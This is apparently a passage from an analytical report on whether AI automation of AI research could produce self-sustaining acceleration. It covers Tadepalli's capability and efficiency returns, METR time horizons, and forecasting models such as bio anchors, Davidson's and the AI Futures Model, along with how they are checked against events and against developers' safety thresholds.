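Even with plenty of compute, people may remain a bottleneck. Tadepalli objects to the standard growth equation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, so doing a task better with the same compute also counts as a gain in efficiency.

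Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and chips that can run the equivalent of another 1,000. If AI learns to do almost every task but becomes no more efficient, the company never has more than 2,000 researchers' worth of labour. It only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. If AI instead becomes limitlessly efficient but can do only some of the tasks, the people doing the rest hold everything up. Research effort then cannot exceed

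number of people × (1 ÷ human-only share)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well extra output on one research task makes up for too little on another, which is different from the σ that Whitfill and Wu estimated. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum output is 5.9 times what people could do alone if they have to do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if they have to do a tenth. Both limits apply at once, so fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

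Each limit has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This gives two versions of r, and both must be above 1. The efficiency returns are the ordinary r, and the capability returns are its counterpart for the limit set by people:

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

The lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. Unlike in Eth and Davidson's account, AI never has to take over every task. The share of tasks only people can do need not reach zero, as long as it keeps shrinking fast enough.

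### Turning time horizons into automated work

Measuring capability returns requires knowing how quickly the human-only share shrinks, but there is no public list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but it published only totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons, measures a task's difficulty by the time it takes a skilled person, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the share of all working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

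The last ingredient is how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, in which the share of work in tasks longer than the horizon falls by the same factor every time the horizon doubles:

human-only share = share at a 4-hour horizon × (horizon in hours ÷ 4)^(−k)

The main estimate of the tail index *k* is 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, which automates about 60% of the remaining work. The table shows how much of that work is left after further doublings, for this value and for both ends of Tadepalli's range.

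| Tail index *k* | After 1 doubling | After 2 | After 3 | Doublings until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 70% | 49% | 34% | 12.8 |
| 1.31 | 40% | 16% | 7% | 5.1 |
| 1.87 | 27% | 7% | 2% | 3.6 |

The time horizon has grown by 1.93 a year in logarithms since 2023, which means it doubled every 131 days. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop if compute were fixed, so only the 46% due to better software counts. With research input growing by 0.86 a year,

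capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = about 3.5

Tadepalli gets 3.45 from unrounded inputs. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research input cuts the human-only share to about 40% of its previous level and raises the limit set by people about elevenfold, when a twofold rise would be enough.

### Why the simulations are so evenly split

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times.

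| | Main estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only capability grew fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. The median for capability is well below the main estimate because the ranges for σ and *k* extend further down than up.

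The 49%, like the 56%, depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so Tadepalli does not call it the probability of an intelligence explosion. The data are also noisy and describe past AI research done by people. A more dependable result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The main estimate is so close to the threshold that lowering efficiency returns by 6% would rule out an explosion in the model.

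### Testing the assumptions

Capability returns stay above 1 with any one pessimistic input, but a low σ and a low *k* together push them below 1. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.35. If *k* is 0.52 instead of 1.31, they fall to about 1.4. With both changes they fall to 0.54, and people's time becomes the bottleneck. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, and the value of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of the whole economy.

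The Pareto tail is based on little data. Tadepalli fitted it to 96 METR tasks with measured human times. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5. Fitting the same curve to all tasks above one hour gives the low value of 0.52. AI research projects can take months, so the calculation extends the curve far beyond the measurements. METR also selected its tasks for testing models, and they are not a sample of AI researchers' daily work.

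A fixed tail also means that no kind of work resists automation permanently. If people always had to do 5% of the tasks, perhaps because nobody could check an AI system's choices of research direction, the human-only share would stop shrinking and progress could not accelerate indefinitely. Progress could still speed up a lot first, because output would be capped at about 2,200 times what people produce alone at σ = 0.61, and 20 times at σ = 0.

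Measuring difficulty by task length is a bigger simplification. Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and models fail some short tasks while completing long ones. The choice of a 50% success rate matters less, because the calculation uses only the pace at which horizons double, and that pace has been the same at 50% and 80%.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of the formula. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the hours in METR's sample. Given that share, the formula implies that a model with Claude Opus 4.6's 719-minute horizon could do 82% of the work. But according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did only 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 with no more than high-level supervision. Most of the gap is probably due to the 1% leaving out work that people supervised more closely,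 since AI was writing over 80% of the company's approved code by May. Still, the gap shows that being able to do tasks of a given length is very different from taking over the work.

Tadepalli's calculation uses only the speed of automation, not its level, but Anthropic's figure implies a different speed too. It rose to 26% by August, so the share left to people fell from 99% to 74% in five months. At that rate, capability returns would be about 0.96 instead of 3.45. Five months near the start of automation are a poor guide to the long run, because the human-only share changes slowly at first even if AI is improving fast. Still, efficiency may not be the only condition close to its threshold.

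The model also leaves out compute for experiments. Including it would add a third way for the acceleration to fail and, with Ho and Whitfill's weights, would cut efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.36. Another omission, which makes acceleration look less likely, is AI that chooses research directions better than the best people do. The model treats such judgement only as greater efficiency on tasks that AI can already do, although other forecasters expect it to drive an explosion.

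### Data and training time

Adding researchers and chips does not automatically add training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also be unable to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this limit in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training recipe, run it and measure the loss. In biology, the equivalent test may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. If data is scarce, AI could therefore speed up AI research while its abilities in other fields improve much more slowly.

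Data also matter for r. In Patel and Han's small models, better data saved more compute than better model recipes did. Ho and Whitfill think a large role for data would make a software explosion less likely, but add that AI systems could themselves improve data by filtering text, checking answers and building new practice tasks. Much of the improvement Patel and Han measured came from selecting better text from the web, which is the kind of work AI systems can take over. But selection cannot continue indefinitely, because a large model eventually runs out of good text.

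Training runs take time as well as compute, and the largest currently take three months or more. With a fixed number of chips, finishing a run sooner means taking chips from other work. For example, a company using half its chips for a 90-day run could finish in 45 days by using all of them, but it could not run any AI researchers or experiments in the meantime. Davidson concluded that retraining would slow an explosion without stopping it, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far developers can shorten runs through better algorithms or improve models without retraining them.

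METR (2026) lists shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last. Two METR researchers who helped write a paper on the economics of the question do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and have published a list of the data companies would need to release to narrow the range of possible outcomes.

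## Building a forecast and checking it against events

Forecasters cannot wait for companies to release that data, so they combine rough estimates of each part into a date. Most of their models measure progress in effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If growth stays constant, the time left until a given capability is

years = log(required effective compute ÷ today's) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

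The growth factor is the product of the growth in spending, the improvement in chips per dollar and the gain from better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grows 4.5 times a year and that better algorithms add a gain of 3 times, for a factor of 13.5. Including Anthropic's informal estimate of another threefold gain from post-training raises the factor to about 40. The table shows how long a 100-million-fold increase would take at these rates and at two others discussed below.

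| Growth of effective compute per year | Years to a 100-million-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 14.4 |
| 10.7 times | 7.8 |
| 13.5 times | 7.1 |
| 40 times | 5.0 |

Setting the requirement ten times too low moves the forecast date by only about a year if the growth factor is 10.7. Using a growth factor of 3.6 when the true one is 10.7 moves the date by almost seven years.

The growth factor also changes once AI systems do part of the research. The main forecasting models differ in how they handle this feedback and in how they set the required compute.

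### Comparing machines with brains and evolution

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much a transformative model would need, so Cotra took several estimates from biology. One was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. For others, she assumed a model that computes about as much as a human brain and estimated how much training it would need.

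The compute needed for training depends on how far ahead the model has to plan. One training example that takes an hour of thought requires as much compute as 3,600 examples that take a second each. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks, and weighted all the anchors by how plausible they seemed. The median date was around 2050.

### Davidson's gap as the slope of a cost curve

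Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) keeps the comparison with the brain but adds automation. It splits AI research and chip development into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster.

How long this transition lasts depends mainly on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. The gap measures how steeply cost rises with capability, where capability is the share of tasks AI can do. Suppose a system that can do 20% of tasks costs $1 billion to train. With a 100-fold gap, a system that can do all of them would cost $100 billion using the same methods and chips, which a few companies might pay. With a million-fold gap, it would cost $1 quadrillion, so better methods and cheaper chips would have to close most of the gap. If the gap were very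 small, a slight increase in effective compute would produce a jump in capability.

In the invented example below, doing all tasks takes 100 million times today's effective compute, which initially grows 10.7-fold a year. That gap consists of four successive hundredfold increases. Automation has no effect on the pace during the first, then raises it to 1.5, 2 and 4 times the original during the second, third and fourth.

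| | 100-fold gap | Million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time until AI can do 20% of tasks | 5.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Time from 20% to all tasks | 1.2 years | 3.5 years |
| Time until AI can do all tasks | 7.0 years | 5.5 years |

Without automation, both columns would end at 7.8 years. The larger gap lengthens the transition but also ends it sooner, because AI starts helping with research much earlier. This holds only if the forecaster fixes the requirement for all tasks. If the forecaster fixes the 20% level instead, a larger gap delays full automation.

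Davidson's median estimate of the time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. He thought there was about a 65% chance that software alone would then improve faster and faster, but expected this acceleration to end after a 100- to 1,000-fold gain.

Epoch AI's GATE model sets its requirement the same way and also models automation. With its median settings, it predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, will arrive in 2034.

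### Adding research taste

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases the requirement on METR's time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors had earlier written *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Here they extrapolate the time horizons to the level at which they think AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, and they call such a system an Automated Coder.

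The model then tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Taste matters because, once coding is automated, compute soon limits how many experiments can be run. For example, a company might have enough compute for 100 experiments a month, of which five lead to an improvement. Faster programmers cannot add many more experiments once the chips are busy, but a researcher whose experiments succeed twice as often gets ten improvements from the same chips. Once AI matches the taste of the best human researcher, the model treats AI research as fully automated.

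What happens next depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. AI Futures Project estimates this from how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how much research each efficiency gain takes. At the median settings, if only taste improves, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research takes 20% longer than the last. If the first takes 100 days, the next three take 120, 144 and 173. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

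Progress can still be fast in the median case, where taste does not produce self-sustaining acceleration, because the model also includes growing compute. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight, and leaves out superhuman taste and full automation of coding. Its median for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. A forecaster can therefore reach dates in the early 2030s without most of the AI Futures Model's detail. The two models rely on some of the same trends, so their agreement does not independently confirm either forecast.

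### How to test a forecasting model

A test has to start from a frozen copy of the model with its original settings, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model can make it agree with whatever happens. The tester compares each input with the later data, then reruns the frozen model with the corrected inputs. If the rerun matches events, the inputs were wrong. If it still misses, the structure is probably wrong too. The tester should also compare the model's forecast with a straight line fitted to the data available when the model was made, to see whether the extra parameters were justified.

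John Crox did much of this for Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the results to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The table's forecast figure for compute is implied by the other two.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
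| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had acknowledged that she had studied this input least. Her main source was OpenAI's study of image recognition, in which efficiency rose by a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on that goal directly. This adjustment made her estimate less accurate, but even the study's own rate would have been far too low.

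With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 instead of the early 2040s. Alexander concludes that the model's structure was sound and that one bad input caused most of the error. The evidence supports only part of this conclusion. Compute kept growing and AI kept improving with it, as the models predicted. But AGI has not arrived, so the models' estimates of the compute it requires remain untested. The 2030 date matches what many forecasters now expect, but that doesn't show it is correct. The "actual" figure for algorithms is also an estimate. Ho and colleagues' interval for language models runs from 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, which would put the growth of effective compute anywhere between 6 and 23 times a year.

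*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It agrees with Yudkowsky that averaging several guesses about something nobody understands does not produce a good number. Alexander replies that the most plausible anchor, a human brain planning over hours to days, lies near the average of them all, so removing the others barely changes the result. The forecast therefore depends little on how the anchors are weighted, but the brain may still be the wrong comparison.

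Simpler forecasts have done at least as well so far. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each compared the growth of computing power with the number of operations a brain performs, and predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. If it arrives around 2030, their predictions will have been closer than those of a far more careful report written twenty years later.

The gap, the part of Davidson's model that matters most for a threshold, is still untested. Tadepalli's estimate of how research work is spread across short and long tasks allows a rough check. With the main value of the tail index, AI goes from being able to do 20% of research work to 99% in 4.8 doublings of the time horizon, or a year and a half at a doubling every 3.6 months. With the low value, it takes 12.2 doublings, or more than three and a half years. Both results fall within Davidson's interval, although he counted all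 cognitive tasks and Tadepalli counted only AI research.

### What the authors of the AI Futures Model changed

The revisions to the AI Futures Model show errors in both structure and inputs. With typical settings, the model behind *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 version put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years of delay to a smaller effect of automation before that milestone. The old model had a bug, and it assumed that an AI which doubled the pace of research would keep it doubled forever, without ideas getting harder to find. Including compute for experiments added another year. Better data would not have fixed these structural errors. The other two years came from new estimates of the inputs.

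Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the best model's horizon were one hour and a working year had 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon would take 12.6 doublings to reach and a one-year horizon 11. Reaching three years would take 5.8 years at the old pace of 5.5 months per doubling, while reaching one year would take 3.7 years at the new pace of four months.

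Kokotajlo corrected only the pace using data on the trend itself. The required horizon and the shape of the trend are judgements. He changed the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. For the shape, his December forecast assumed that each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last. Assuming a plain exponential instead would have moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034.

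By mid-2026 the group preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simple version of its forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo estimated a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 would therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Forecasts based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement somewhat encouraging, but the same few people chose the settings for all three methods, and Lifland had looked at some results of the uplift model before choosing his.

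The group also compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario, and in mid-2026 it judged that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some predictions had failed outright, such as the one that China would merge its AI projects. All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slow it down, missed dates will not prove the forecasts wrong.

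Forecasts over a single year are easier to score. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

A good one-year forecast can look bad partway through the year. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the forecast much too conservative. In November, METR's highest estimate for a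 public model was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast now looks more accurate than Cotra thought in March.

### Measuring how much research AI already does

That figure comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed in the spring. If this continues, the horizon will be about 1,000 hours, or six months of work, by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues give the same date for automating AI research projects that take months.

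Errors in the level of the horizon barely affect such a forecast. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which equals at most two months of progress at the current pace. Omissions from the task set matter more. METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and none of the evaluations the models designed was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

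*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It gave AI systems and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task. The efficiency of AI systems has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

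The two results are compatible if models are good at choosing experiments to reach a goal that someone else has made measurable, but poor at deciding what is worth measuring. *TasteVal* is directly relevant to the compute bottleneck, because a researcher who needs less than half the compute can do more than twice as much with the same chips. It does not show whether better taste speeds up the next improvement in taste, which would require knowing how much research went into each gain.

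Tests outside a company also can't show how much of its work AI takes over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates this from the company's own agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Estimated human time | Done without help, March 2026 | Done without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
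| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If three and six hours are taken as the typical task lengths in these two bands, a curve like METR's fitted to them crosses 50% at about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October. The horizon on OpenAI's real work would then be less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours and would double about every five months. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the difference is large enough that a forecaster should not treat METR's horizon as the length of research task a company can hand to an agent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

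OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At Ord's figure of $120 an hour for an engineer, that would pay for two and a half days of human work. If agents worked at 3% of the human cost, as METR's records of successful runs suggest, the same $2,400 would buy work that would take a person about 80 days. Researchers' output has clearly not risen that much, so a large part of the spending probably goes to failed attempts, exploration and work nobody would have paid a person to do.

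### From faster progress to researchers' productivity

METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced twice as fast since October 2025, which implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works backwards from this estimate by splitting capability growth into contributions from training compute and software. If each contributed half of the old pace and compute growth has not changed, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because she is unsure how much of the speed-up is due to AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

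If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive for software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it requires a larger gain, which Cotra estimates at roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and Cotra's result depends on weighting labour and compute equally.

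Kokotajlo's simple formula shows how much the choice of uplift estimate affects the forecast. The table uses his five-month doubling time and his target of 20, starting from the date of each estimate.

| Present uplift | Basis | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | low end of a METR study, probably too low | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median, mid-2026 | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |
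| 12 | informal reports by Anthropic staff, November 2026 | 4 |

The last row applies an estimate for all research work to a formula meant for coding, so it is only an illustration. But the spread of more than three years comes from a quantity that companies could measure today by randomly assigning tasks to researchers with and without AI.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets this threshold when overall capabilities advance, or seem about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

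Anthropic wrote in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's assessment. This is uncertain, because the interval Mowshowitz reports, 1.3 to 3, includes speeds well below 2.

The 2025 versions of other companies' frameworks set different tests. OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement included a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind had a level for AI that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly comparable cost.

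These thresholds are useful triggers for safety measures because a company can tell from its own records whether it has crossed them. None of them marks the point where acceleration becomes self-sustaining, which depends on returns to research. If AI doubled the pace of research once and then added nothing more, Anthropic would cross its threshold but no explosion would follow. A company with an r just above 1 could also accelerate so gradually that it stayed below a twofold speed-up for years.

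An observer could detect self-sustaining acceleration only if the pace kept rising while compute and human staff grew no faster than before. One doubling of the pace at one company is not enough to establish this. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.
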